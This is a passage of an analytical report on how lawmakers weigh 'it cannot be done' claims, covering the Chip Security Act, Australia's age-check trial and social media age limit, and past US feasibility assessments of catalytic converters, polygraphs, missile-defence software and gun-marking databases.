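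Meanwhile, the bill became easier to comply with. The original version gave the government 180 days to impose the requirement. By August 2025, the text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, lists on-site audits and company certifications as alternatives to delay-based checks. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the bill's lead sponsor, Bill Huizenga, acknowledged that it had benefited from "industry feedback". He didn't say which changes came from that feedback or whether feasibility was the reason for them, so the influence gets the middle grade.

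The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the central clause of that version, which requires a mechanism that can show, as reliably as is practicable, whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. The techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. If officials decided that delay-based checks weren't feasible on that day, a later demonstration might not change what the law required. The EU's duty to mark AI content, by contrast, refers to the state of the art, so it can become stricter as methods improve.

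The bill isn't yet law. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that senators expected to include it in the annual defence bill. Negotiations were still under way in November, with a final text due in December. Doubts about feasibility haven't stopped the bill so far, and they are only one reason for the delay. Transformer describes the White House as increasingly concerned with protecting American chip companies' market share, and foreign customers may distrust chips that report their location.

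### Which claims a working example refutes

Each meaning of "it cannot be done" needs different evidence to refute it:

| Meaning | What would refute it | Evidence on chip location |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do it at all | One working example | An early demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips refutes this |
| Nobody can do it perfectly | Nothing, since no test can prove a method unbeatable | True, but the bill doesn't demand perfection |
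| It costs too much | Cost records from companies of different sizes | Estimates are low for Nvidia, but there are no such records for smaller chip makers |
| We can't do it | A demonstration on the speaker's own product | Nvidia's software refutes this for its newest chips |
| Nobody can do it yet | A working system before the deadline | Nvidia's system works with cooperative customers, but nobody has published a test against smugglers |

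Nvidia's software is therefore weaker evidence than the bill's supporters might like. The trade association could fairly reply that by "untested" it meant untested against smugglers. Its word "potentially" is harder to defend, because no experiment could prove that something isn't potentially infeasible. Congress could usefully have asked what the association meant and what result would change its mind.

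The remedy would also depend on which kind of impossibility is being claimed. If compliance isn't possible yet, that is a reason for a later deadline, which car makers sought when they objected to emissions limits. If a particular company can't comply, the reason may only be that it chose a design that makes compliance difficult, which was partly the case when OpenAI claimed it couldn't correct a date of birth in ChatGPT. Only if no one can comply at all is there a reason to drop the duty. In California, recalling downloaded models was impossible in this sense, but the bill had never required it.

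The burden of proof is reversed when the claim is that a problem has been solved. Explaining one answer from a small model doesn't show that researchers understand AI models in general, and a single leading model that nobody can explain is enough to refute Andreessen Horowitz's claim. The firm used that claim to ask lawmakers to leave out a safeguard, so it should have named the advances and shown that they worked on the models it wanted to exempt.

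## What did Australia's trial of age checks establish before its social media age limit?

In 2025 the Australian government paid for a large trial of age checks, before its law barring under-16s from holding social media accounts took effect. The trial established that companies already sold working products that ran on ordinary phones. It also found that face-scanning software let most 15-year-olds pass a check for a minimum age of 16, but the trial's headline findings omitted this result. Three months into the age limit, about four in five children aged 10 to 15 still used the restricted platforms, and around half of the teenagers among them said nobody had checked their age.

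### The law came before the trial

Parliament passed the age limit in late November 2024. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. The trial's advisory board first met on 28 November 2024. The trial's organisers released preliminary findings in June 2025, and the government published the full ten-volume report at the start of September.

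The trial therefore can't have influenced the decision to set a limit. According to the Australian Government's announcement of the report, the online safety regulator, eSafety, was considering the findings while it wrote guidance for platforms. The announcement doesn't connect the findings to any particular rule.

### Who tested what

The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that tests and certifies age-check products, won the contract in an open tender. Vendors volunteered and rated the maturity of their own products. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, with three main approaches:

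- *Age verification* finds a date of birth in a document or official record and links it to the user.
- *Age estimation* predicts age from a face, a voice or hand movements.
- *Age inference* works out a likely age from other facts about the user.

According to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part B Methodology & Ethics* (2025), about 1,250 to 1,300 people took part at 11 schools in five states and territories. The team also ran at least 350 "mystery shopper" tests, in which people tried the products as ordinary users would. It had calculated that a 3% margin of error required 1,067 participants, but that calculation assumes a random sample, which 11 schools can't provide.

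The team tried to fool the products with still photographs in place of live selfies, blurred or altered pictures, hats, glasses and face coverings. It says it also tested masks, deepfakes and recorded video. But some of the mystery shoppers were adults pretending to be under age, the reverse of what a child evading the limit would do. The published scenarios don't include a child asking an older sibling to do the scan, which takes no technical skill. The team did not do full security testing, and it tested defences against fake images only where vendors had enabled them.

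### How face scans performed around the age of 16

Facial age estimation uses a neural network, trained on photographs of people of known age, to predict a user's age from features in a selfie such as skin texture and bone structure. The software compares the predicted age with the limit and usually sends the platform only a pass or fail result.

A common measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and true age. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) gives 1.3 to 1.5 years for the best systems. That is impressive for a guess from one picture, but a fixed age limit depends on how many people end up on the wrong side of it. For a gate at 16, six vendors' systems produced these results:

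| True age | Tests | Share judged to be 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 73% |
| 16 | 770 | 86% |
| 17 | 901 | 91% |
| 18 | 1,987 | 98% |
| 19 | 2,084 | 94% |
| 20 | 1,174 | 96% |
| 21 and over | 1,321 | 99% |

The systems wrongly admitted nearly three in four 15-year-olds and a quarter of children under 13, and wrongly refused 14% of 16-year-olds. The results would have been worse if the team had not left out two more vendors whose systems had performed consistently badly. The figure for 15-year-olds is the least certain. If all six systems scanned the same children, the 374 tests covered only about 60 children, and the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

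The trial team proposed a buffer to handle these errors. A platform accepts people who clearly look old enough, refuses those who clearly look too young and sends everyone in between to a second check. The team thought that anyone who expected the technology to enforce an exact age without a buffer misunderstood it. For a limit of 16, the team suggested that platforms might have to set the threshold at 19 or higher.

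The trial's own figures allow a rough test of that advice. Suppose the age estimates for 15-year-olds follow a bell curve with the standard deviation the team published, 2.92 years. For 73% of them to come out at 16 or over, the average estimate must be about 17.8. The share still judged to be 19 or over is then

1 − Φ((19 − 17.8) / 2.92) ≈ 34%,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The same curve reproduces the average error published for this age group, about three years, so the assumption seems reasonable. A threshold of 19 would therefore still admit about a third of 15-year-olds. By the same method, it would send roughly half of 16-year-olds to a second check.

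That second check is hard for this age group because younger users are less likely to have official identity documents. Checks were much more accurate for people who did have documents. Verification products were right about 97% of the time in the mystery shopper tests.

The text accompanying these tables sometimes reports better results than the tables do. It describes 11- and 12-year-olds as "reliably rejected" by an age gate at 13, but the table shows the systems admitting 47% of 11-year-olds and 63% of 12-year-olds. It also gives wrongful refusal rates at ages 16 and 17 as 8.5% and 2.6%, while the table shows 13.9% and 8.7%.

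### Differences between groups, and data that vendors kept

Face scans were less accurate for people with the darkest skin. The average error was 3.01 years for them, 18% more than the 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin. The team judged this acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", which American employment regulators devised to detect discrimination in hiring. The team compared each group's error with the average across groups and allowed a ratio of up to 1.25, and the highest ratio was 1.11.

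That test is weak for an age gate, because an average error in years doesn't show how often the gate wrongly blocks or admits each group. The team conceded that this needed further study. It found no statistically significant sign of worse results for First Nations users, but said its samples were too small.

The trial also found that some vendors collected or kept too much data. Without guidance from regulators, they had guessed what investigators might later want. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A Main Report* (2025) reports that some were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. A minority of verification vendors kept full document or biometric data on every user, and a minority of face-scanning vendors kept pictures or numerical data derived from them.

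### How the findings changed on the way to the minister

The main report's first headline is that age checks can be done in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively". Anika Wells, the communications minister, claimed more than this in her summary when she announced the report.

| Subject | Detailed findings | Headline findings | Government summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Face scans admitted 73% of 15-year-olds at a gate of 16 | Age checks can be done "effectively" | Technology is "effective in protecting young Australians" |
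| First Nations users | Samples too small to be sure | Results "broadly consistent", including for Indigenous people | Not mentioned |
| Personal data | Some vendors kept more than they needed | Data handling "robust", with a separate warning about unnecessary retention | Privacy "can be safeguarded" |
| Hiding one's location with a VPN | Some vendors proposed location software, which has accuracy and privacy problems | Not mentioned | Tools exist to "actively address" it |

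The largest change is in the first row. The trial examined whether products could judge a person's age. It didn't measure whether using them reduced the amount of harmful material children saw, so it couldn't show that the technology protects them. The summary also contained no error rates. A member of parliament who relied on it wouldn't have learned that face scans have trouble telling a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, the distinction the law depends on.

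### Objections to the trial

The Age Check Certification Scheme sells certification to companies that sell age checks, though it doesn't sell the checks itself. Several vendors listed its audits or certificates among their credentials, and the trial report recommends developing a formal certification scheme. The team also published each vendor's test report only after the vendor had agreed with the report's description of the product and the findings. This lets vendors catch factual errors, but it also gives them influence over the wording.

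The organisers addressed independence mainly in relation to government. In the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Progress update*, they said that no department had directed them and that they hadn't sought approval for their findings, although they did consider feedback from the department and two regulators. They also had an ethics committee and an outside reviewer, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales. In his published statement, Walsh praised the plan for the trial but didn't assess the results. Rules on assessors' independence could have dealt with the commercial ties before the contract was awarded.

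Another objection is that nobody set a pass mark in advance. The team wrote that acceptable accuracy was a policy question outside its remit. Yet its table for the gate at 16 includes a "certification threshold", given in the text as 95% accuracy, and lists every age group below 18 as failing to meet it. The headline claim didn't change, and no result could have contradicted it because there was no agreed standard for "effectively".

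In the trial, feasibility also tended to mean that products were available. The finding of "no substantial technological limitations" rests largely on products being mature, running on common devices and fitting into a platform's sign-up process. This is good evidence that the technology exists and works under favourable conditions, but much weaker evidence that it is reliable near the age limit or hard for determined teenagers to get around.

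Another headline finding is that the trial independently validated vendors' claims. But the main report also explains that the trial wasn't meant to test whether every product works as claimed. The profile of one vendor, IDMission, gives its system's average error as below one year, then reports that tests found an error above 4.5 years.

The organisers' reply to much of this is that nobody asked them to judge policy. The trade publication Biometric Update quotes them as saying that whether and how to require age checks "remain a matter for government and Parliament". This is a fair defence against the complaint that they didn't recommend for or against the limit, since an assessor can reasonably let elected politicians decide how many 15-year-olds an age check may let through. But the organisers could have put the number who do get through in the headline and left out the word "effectively",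 which is a judgement about how much error is tolerable. Biometric Update's article *Takeaways from the final report on Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial* called the positive finding "unequivocal".

### What happened after the limit took effect

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. These figures don't show how many children left, because Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15. Many of them must have had several accounts, and perhaps many of the accounts were unused.

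Surveys are a better guide. eSafety's *Early days Early Insights* (2026) compares answers from November and December 2025 with those from March and April 2026. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, which eSafety called a modest but statistically significant decline. The follow-up covered 803 children aged 10 to 15, and 81.5% of them had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). Some children may also have hidden an account they weren't supposed to have. A separate university study found that more than 85% of under-16s still used the restricted platforms, according to Australian Herald's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (June 2026).

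These results don't refute the trial's narrower claim that age checks are available, because platforms often didn't use them. Around half of the teenagers still on the apps told eSafety that the platforms had never checked their age, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. In July 2026, testers who had helped design the age-check regime opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16. Nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof of age, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check*. A platform might still detect a child later from their behaviour, but the test shows that a child could open an account on most of these platforms by lying about their age.

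JURIST's *Australia online regulator reports non-compliance with social media ban* (2026) says some platforms that did check ages let children repeat the same check until they passed. In the trial, a 14-year-old had a 59% chance of passing a gate at 16. If each scan were independent, the chance of passing at least once in three tries would be 1 − 0.41³, or 93%. The true figure is probably lower because the face stays the same, though a child can change the lighting or put on make-up. The trial team had warned that some companies using these products had unclear policies on thresholds, and that vendors gave them too little guidance.

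In March 2026 eSafety announced that it was investigating possible breaches and moving towards enforcement. As the commissioner explained in eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, the regulator must prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, not just that some children still have accounts. The trial may be most useful in proving this, because it makes it harder for a platform that never checked anyone's age to argue that no suitable product existed.

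The surveys covered children and their parents, so they don't show how many adults platforms wrongly blocked. The trial's six better systems refused 1.44% of people aged 21 and over when the age limit was set at 16, which gives a rough idea of the risk. At that rate, a platform that scanned a million such adults would wrongly refuse about 14,400 of them, and each would need another way to prove their age.

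## How well did earlier independent feasibility assessments serve lawmakers?

Long before the current debate about AI, American lawmakers asked independent experts whether particular techniques would work. Four well-known cases concerned car exhausts, lie detectors, missile defence and a database of gun markings. The experts' main findings held up wherever later events tested them, although some details did not. Lawmakers responded much less consistently, writing one assessment into law and, in another case, ordering more of a practice that their own advisers had found no evidence for.

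These four cases were hand-picked. All are American, and people remember them partly because the advice was clear and the stakes were high. They can show how an assessment helps or fails, but not how often. They also need to be judged separately on accuracy (whether events bore out the finding) and influence (whether lawmakers acted on it), because an assessment can have one without the other.

### Car exhausts: a feasibility study written into the law

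Before 1970, federal limits on car exhaust had to match what existing technology could do, which gave manufacturers little reason to improve it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest car makers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. The Clean Air Amendments of 1970 instead required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than 1970 models were allowed to, a target that no car on sale could meet.

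Congress expected a dispute over whether anyone could comply. It therefore told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to have the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, study the "technological feasibility of meeting the emission standards". The EPA could postpone the limits only once, for one year, and only if four conditions held:

- The delay was essential to the public interest.
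- The manufacturers had made every effort in good faith.
- The manufacturer asking for the delay had established that effective technology was not available in time.
- Neither the Academy's study nor other information indicated that it was.

The Academy's committee divided feasibility into four questions: whether a system could pass the EPA's certification tests, whether factories could mass-produce it, how it would perform once customers were driving the car, and what it would cost. The main candidate was the catalytic converter, which turns exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases, but lead ruins it. In January 1972 the committee reported that the necessary technology was "not available at this time". It added that the larger manufacturers might still succeed if regulators made allowances, such as letting owners replace the catalyst and ensuring a supply of petrol with very little lead.

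The manufacturers were less guarded. Henry Ford II said the timetable would require "suspension of most U.S. automotive operations", according to Time's *Two Key Decisions*. Five companies applied for the extra year, but EPA administrator William Ruckelshaus refused them in May 1972.

The refusal rested on a prediction. Car makers and their suppliers had submitted data on 500 test vehicles. Only one had met both limits, and none had covered 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to stay within them. The EPA estimated what would happen over that distance with a simple formula:

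*emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor*

The EPA predicted a car's hydrocarbon emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor. For Ford's cars it used 0.80, which implies that the exhaust gets cleaner as the car ages. The Academy had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would put it at 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, within the limit of 0.41, while the Academy's would put it at 0.75, well over the limit. For General Motors, which had done little testing of the type of catalyst the EPA preferred, the agency took the exhaust of cars with no converter and calculated how much a catalyst tested mainly on Fords would have removed.

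### Who has to prove that something is feasible?

The manufacturers went to court, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the EPA. Leventhal (1973), writing for the majority in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, divided the burden of proof according to who held the evidence. The companies had to produce their test results, because nobody else had them. They did, and the results showed cars failing. If the EPA wanted to rely on a prediction that contradicted those results, it had to explain why its method was reliable. It had not explained why a Ford's emissions should fall as the car aged, or estimated how wrong its forecast might be. The court also objected that the EPA had departed from the Academy's conclusion by changing assumptions without giving adequate reasons.

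How much proof to demand depended on which mistake would do more harm. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that wrongly refusing a delay was the safer error, because the agency could relax the limits later but could hardly restore them once companies had relied on a delay. Leventhal replied that relaxing them late would punish the company that had tried hardest. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors, and if it equipped its factories for the strict limit and the EPA then loosened it for everyone, Ford would be selling cars that were cleaner but drove worse than its rivals'. A shutdown was unlikely, but about one American job in seven depended on car production. The harm from a year's delay looked small by comparison, because the Academy had estimated that it would add little pollution. The 1974 models already emitted 80% less hydrocarbon than uncontrolled cars.

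The manufacturers won only part of what they wanted. General Motors had argued that "available" could refer only to technology that existed when a company applied for the delay. The court rejected this because engineers could keep improving a design for much of the two years before production. A law meant to force the development of new technology would mean little if that technology had to exist already. The court also did not grant the delay itself, since the EPA had yet to decide whether the companies had acted in good faith.

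Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could assess deterioration factors at all. He would have required the EPA to let opponents question its witnesses and challenge its method before it decided. His objection is serious because the majority's reasoning depended on judges understanding a dispute between engineers. But the Academy's work made this easier by giving the court a second set of assumptions to compare with the EPA's.

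### How the forecasts turned out

Five days after the ruling, the National Academy of Sciences (1973) sent Congress a new report that reached a different conclusion. It found that four types of system would meet the 1975 limits in certification tests: an ordinary engine with a catalyst, a diesel, and two less common petrol engines. It also found that manufacturers could build enough of them to satisfy demand, at an average cost of $160 more per catalyst-equipped car than in 1973. The Academy attached conditions similar to those of 1972 and warned that it had no data on how the systems would wear in customers' hands.

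The two reports are consistent, because the first described the technology "at this time" and the engineers then had another year to work on it. But anyone who quoted the 1972 finding in the spring of 1973 would have been relying on an outdated assessment.

In April Ruckelshaus nonetheless granted the delay. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), a record of hearings, prints his reasons. His main concern had shifted from whether a catalyst could clean exhaust to the fear that fitting catalysts to every new car at once would cause shortages and manufacturing defects serious enough to disrupt the economy. He therefore set interim limits that would require catalysts on all new passenger cars in California, about a tenth of the national market, and on only some cars elsewhere.

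| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled car | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit for 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim limit for 1975, outside California | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

According to *The auto pollution muddle* (White, 1973), all parties condemned the compromise, and Time reported that the chairman of General Motors was "dismayed" by interim limits he considered too strict. But the compromise worked better than its critics expected. In *Clean Air Act* (1975), Muskie placed in the Congressional Record a Science magazine article that compared the industry's forecasts with what happened. In 1973 General Motors had said that putting catalysts in its 1975 models was out of the question, but by March 1975 they were in 85% of its cars. The 1975 models had achieved 83% of the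 reduction Congress wanted. They also used less fuel, because engineers no longer had to detune the engine to limit emissions.

That last result went against the Academy's expectation that cars with catalysts would use significantly more fuel than 1973 models. The comparison isn't exact, because the Academy was describing cars that met the original limits and the 1975 models met looser ones. Still, an assessor can be right about whether a device works and wrong about its side effects.

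The original limits took longer to come into force. By June 1975 they had been postponed to 1978 models, according to the White House (1975), and after Congress amended the law again, the hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981. The manufacturers' claim that they couldn't meet the limits in 1975 was therefore never fully tested, but their broader warning about catalysts was, and it proved wrong. The Academy's influence gets the strongest grade because Congress made its study a condition of any delay, and both the court and the EPA discussed it at length. Even so, the EPA refused a delay when the Academy had said the technology was unavailable, and granted one after the Academy had said it was available.

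### Lie detectors: the same warning twice

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while they answer questions, and an examiner infers from the pattern whether they are lying. In 1983 the Reagan administration moved to let federal agencies test employees much more widely, to trace leaks and to screen people with access to highly classified information. Representatives Jack Brooks and Frank Horton of the House Committee on Government Operations asked for a review of the evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until Congress closed it in 1995, produced the review, *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983).

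The committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment to consider only whether the test was valid, meaning whether it measured what it was supposed to measure, and to leave out privacy, ethics and whether the test was useful for other reasons. The office's staff ran no experiments. They examined six earlier reviews, whose average accuracy figures ranged from 64% to 98%, then selected 24 studies that met minimum scientific standards. All 24 concerned investigations of specific crimes. In the ten that used real cases, examiners correctly identified 86.3% of guilty people on average and wrongly judged 19.1% of innocent people to be lying. The share of innocent people misjudged ranged from 0% to 75% across those studies.

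Given that spread, the Office of Technology Assessment refused to give a single accuracy figure for the polygraph. It concluded that the test did better than chance in criminal investigations, but that research had not shown it to be valid for screening staff. The difference is partly that police have already narrowed the list to a few suspects, while very few of the employees being screened are likely to be guilty. The office calculated that if one employee in 1,000 was leaking secrets and the test was 95% valid, it would flag the leaker and about 50 innocent colleagues. The Central Intelligence Agency said it had classified research supporting its own use of the test, but the office did not review that research.

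The administration suspended its plan for wider polygraph testing in early 1984, after Congress had imposed a temporary restriction. Because of that timing, and because opponents also objected on privacy grounds, the review gets the middle grade of influence. Its link to the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 is less direct. The act generally restricted the use of polygraphs to screen job applicants but exempted government employers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* explains. The review was about government employees and hardly discussed the private-sector workers whom the act protected.

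In March 1999, sixteen years after the review, the Department of Energy began screening about 800 people in high-risk programmes because intelligence had suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. That autumn Congress ordered the department to screen 13,000. The energy secretary, Bill Richardson, replied that testing 800 would be enough, but Congress widened the programme again the following year. Many of those affected were scientists at weapons laboratories, who protested that the test was unscientific. In 2001 Congress told the department to redesign the programme in light of a study that the National Academy of Sciences was already conducting.

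The National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, published that study as *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its committee used 57 studies to estimate accuracy, and again nearly all the relevant evidence concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It concluded that such tests could tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", and that screening was almost certainly less accurate. To show what this meant for an employer, the committee calculated the results of testing 10,000 staff, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index (the same measure as AUC) of 0.90, which was higher than it thought the polygraph could achieve.

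| How the examiner sets the test | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal staff who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the sensitive setting, only one in 200 people who failed would be a spy. With the cautious setting, the test would classify more than 99.5% of staff correctly but miss eight of the ten spies. No threshold avoids both problems, which the committee called an "unacceptable choice." It advised federal agencies not to rely on the test to screen employees.

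The National Research Council also considered usefulness, which the 1983 review had left out. If people believe that the polygraph works, the prospect of a test may deter them from spying or prompt them to confess. But the council warned that officials can trust the polygraph too much and relax other precautions. Considering usefulness made the assessment fairer than a finding on accuracy alone, because intelligence agencies defended the test largely by the admissions it produced. It also gave the Department of Energy a way to keep its polygraph programme.

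In April 2003 the department proposed to keep polygraph screening, and said this was compatible with the study because it used the results only to trigger further investigation. Senators from both parties objected. By September the deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, was recommending a cut in the number of people potentially affected, from more than 20,000 to about 4,500. The final rule, issued in autumn 2006, limited testing to cases with a specific cause and some random checks. The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people, and again described its policy as consistent with the study.

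Officials therefore cited the same report both to support keeping the programme and to support cutting it by about 90%. A citation in the official record normally gets the highest grade for influence, but here the fall in numbers is better evidence. The change took more than three years and covered one department. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon increased its own screening in 2008.

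Later events can't show how accurate the advice was, because nobody knows how many spies have passed a polygraph and never been caught. Polygraphs certainly miss some spies. Aldrich Ames, a Soviet agent inside the CIA, passed in 1986 and 1991, but his case doesn't show how common such misses are. Stronger support for the 1983 review comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), in which a second committee, with 20 more years of research to draw on, reached almost the same conclusion. The committee still found the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak".

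### Missile defence: a forecast that nobody could check

President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983 to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete" by shooting them down, partly from space. Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether this was possible. Its *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) concluded that the United States could not assure its population's survival if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. The Soviets could respond to any defence with more missiles, decoys or attacks on defensive satellites. This finding concerned near-perfect protection. The office treated partial defence, which might make an attacker less sure of success, as a separate question.

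Software became the most disputed part of the proposed missile defense. A battle would last minutes, so computers would have to track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons with little human help. In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel on the subject. He argued that engineers come to trust large programs by using them and correcting the errors they find. Nobody could test this one under real conditions without a nuclear war, and its designers couldn't know in advance what the enemy would do.

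The rest of the panel disagreed. In a report that December, they accepted that software was a central difficulty but blamed designs that relied on tight central control. They argued that a looser network of stations, each able to work alone, would be easier to test in parts and could keep working if some stations failed. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, also thought that engineers could build the software. Other supporters pointed to the telephone network, which was huge and kept working despite errors. Parnas's side answered that telephone engineers got daily practice and that nobody was trying to destroy the network while they repaired it.

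Congress then ordered a second study, on the system's software and its ability to survive an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment worked from briefings, workshops and existing research. In *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), it found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It concluded that officials would have no sound basis for confidence in the software. It didn't call the software impossible to write, which would have been a less careful claim and easier to refute. A decentralised design might lower the risk of total failure, but the system would still be untested in real war.

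Congress kept funding the research, though usually with less than the administration requested. The Clinton administration ended the programme in its original form in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the government had spent about $30 billion. The studies gave opponents better arguments, but so much else had changed that we give their influence only the weakest grade. Nobody built the system, so the forecast about its software remains untested. Later missile defences have hit targets in trials, but they are designed to stop far smaller attacks.

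### Gun markings: a database that could be built and wouldn't help

A gun leaves marks on the cartridge cases it fires. American police photograph cases from crime scenes and use a computer to compare them with cases from other crimes. An examiner then checks any promising match under a microscope. After sniper shootings around Washington in October 2002, members of Congress introduced several bills for a much larger system, according to The Washington Times (2008). Every new gun would be test-fired before sale, so that a case found at a murder scene might lead detectives to the shop that sold the gun. Maryland and New York already had such databases.

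In 2004 the research arm of the Justice Department asked the National Academies to assess the idea. Its unusually complete questions covered whether the marks are unique and repeatable, how likely a search would be to find the right gun, what consequences errors would have, and how much the results would help detectives. The government also named the three policies it was considering: keeping the existing crime-scene database, improving it, or adding the national one. The committee did its own calculations and had government scientists compare ordinary photographs with three-dimensional measurements of test-fired cases.

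The National Research Council's *Ballistic Imaging* (Cork, Rolph and colleagues, 2008) concluded that a national database of all new and imported guns was "not advisable at this time", though not because the data would be hard to store. Its feasibility chapter assumes a million new guns a year and ten minutes' work on each, which comes to about 167,000 hours a year, or 19 workstations running day and night. In a 1935 textbook, the firearms expert Julian Hatcher had called a similar plan hopeless because one person would need four or five years to search a single year's output of one type of gun from one manufacturer, but computers had since removed that objection.

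The problem of picking out the right gun remained unsolved. Weapons of the same model leave very similar marks, so a search returns more near-matches as the database gains more of them. The committee expected the list of candidates to be too long for detectives to use. The brand of ammunition also changes the marks, and a criminal would probably use a different brand from the one in the manufacturer's test. Even a perfect search would have missed the huge number of guns already in circulation, and revolvers, which don't eject their cases. In the terms used for AI safety techniques, the database was possible in principle and affordable enough to consider, but unreliable at the scale the law would have required.

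The firearm examiners' association, AFTE (2008), had "no quarrel" with this conclusion. Its support is useful because its members work with such evidence and might have gained from a larger system. Cork and colleagues also did not dismiss the whole field because of one negative finding. They considered the crime-scene database valuable and made 15 recommendations for improving it. They also called for research on microstamping, in which a manufacturer engraves parts of a gun so that they print a code on each cartridge case. California had already passed a law requiring microstamping.

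Congress never created the national database. But it had not created one before the study either, and federal law bars the government from setting up a gun registry, so the study gets the weakest grade for influence on that outcome. The states provided the closest thing to a test. New York stopped funding its database in 2012. Maryland repealed its law in 2015, after spending about $5 million and collecting more than 300,000 cartridge cases, which, according to the state police, had not solved a single crime.

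This bears out the committee's advice, with one reservation. The National Research Council had noted in 2008 that the state databases produced few matches partly because police seldom searched them, since a search meant taking the evidence to a special site. A database that police seldom search will fail even if the technology works. But easier access would not have shortened the list of candidate matches, and a national system would have covered many more guns.

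### Being right and being heeded

No systematic study seems to have compared a representative set of feasibility assessments with what happened later. The closest research is on the cost of regulation. In 2000 the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecast and actual costs for more than two dozen environmental and workplace rules, mostly American. Regulators had overestimated the total cost more often than they had underestimated it. This result fits the catalytic converter case, but it concerns cost rather than whether something works, and most of the forecasts came from the regulators themselves.

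Without such a study, nobody can say how often independent assessors are right. Three of these four assessments advised caution about a technique. Cautious forecasts are easier to get right, and if lawmakers follow one, the technique is never used in a way that could disprove the forecast. The car case is the most informative because the Academy made a positive forecast with a date, and factories then built the product.

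These assessments' influence on lawmakers depended more on their formal role in the decision than on their accuracy. The 1983 and 2003 polygraph reports reached similar conclusions, yet Congress expanded screening after the first and a department cut it after the second. Congress had told the department to take the 2003 study into account, and senators complained when the department appeared not to. One committee had requested the 1983 review, and by 1999 no one was required to return to it. The Clean Air Act tied the decision to the assessment even more closely, because the EPA could not lawfully grant a delay without addressing the Academy's findings.

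| Assessment | Who ordered it | Main evidence | Did events bear it out? | Influence on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhausts, 1972–73 | Congress, by law | Manufacturers' tests and design reviews | Largely, though it was too pessimistic about fuel use | Strongest grade |
| Polygraphs, 1983 | A House committee | 24 published studies and six earlier reviews | A second committee agreed, but there is no count of missed spies | Middle grade in 1984, ignored in 1999 |
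| Polygraphs, 2003 | Department of Energy, with Congress requiring it to consider the results | 57 studies and a worked example | As for 1983 | Strongest grade, after three years and in one department |
| Missile defence, 1985 and 1988 | Congress | Briefings, workshops and existing research | Untested, since nobody built the system | Weakest grade |
| Gun markings, 2008 | Justice Department | Calculations and laboratory comparisons | Yes, as far as two state databases can show | Weakest grade |

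## How can a claim that a technique works, or cannot work, be tested?

Testing a claim that a technique works requires stating the claim in numbers and deciding beforehand what result would disprove it. The test needs material the vendor has never seen and attackers who are free to change their approach. Many AI defences have done well against a fixed list of attacks but failed against people who studied the defence first. One working example can refute a claim that a technique cannot work, but failed attempts never quite prove it. Findings about either kind of claim go out of date.

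The order of the steps matters, since some are worth little once people have seen the results:

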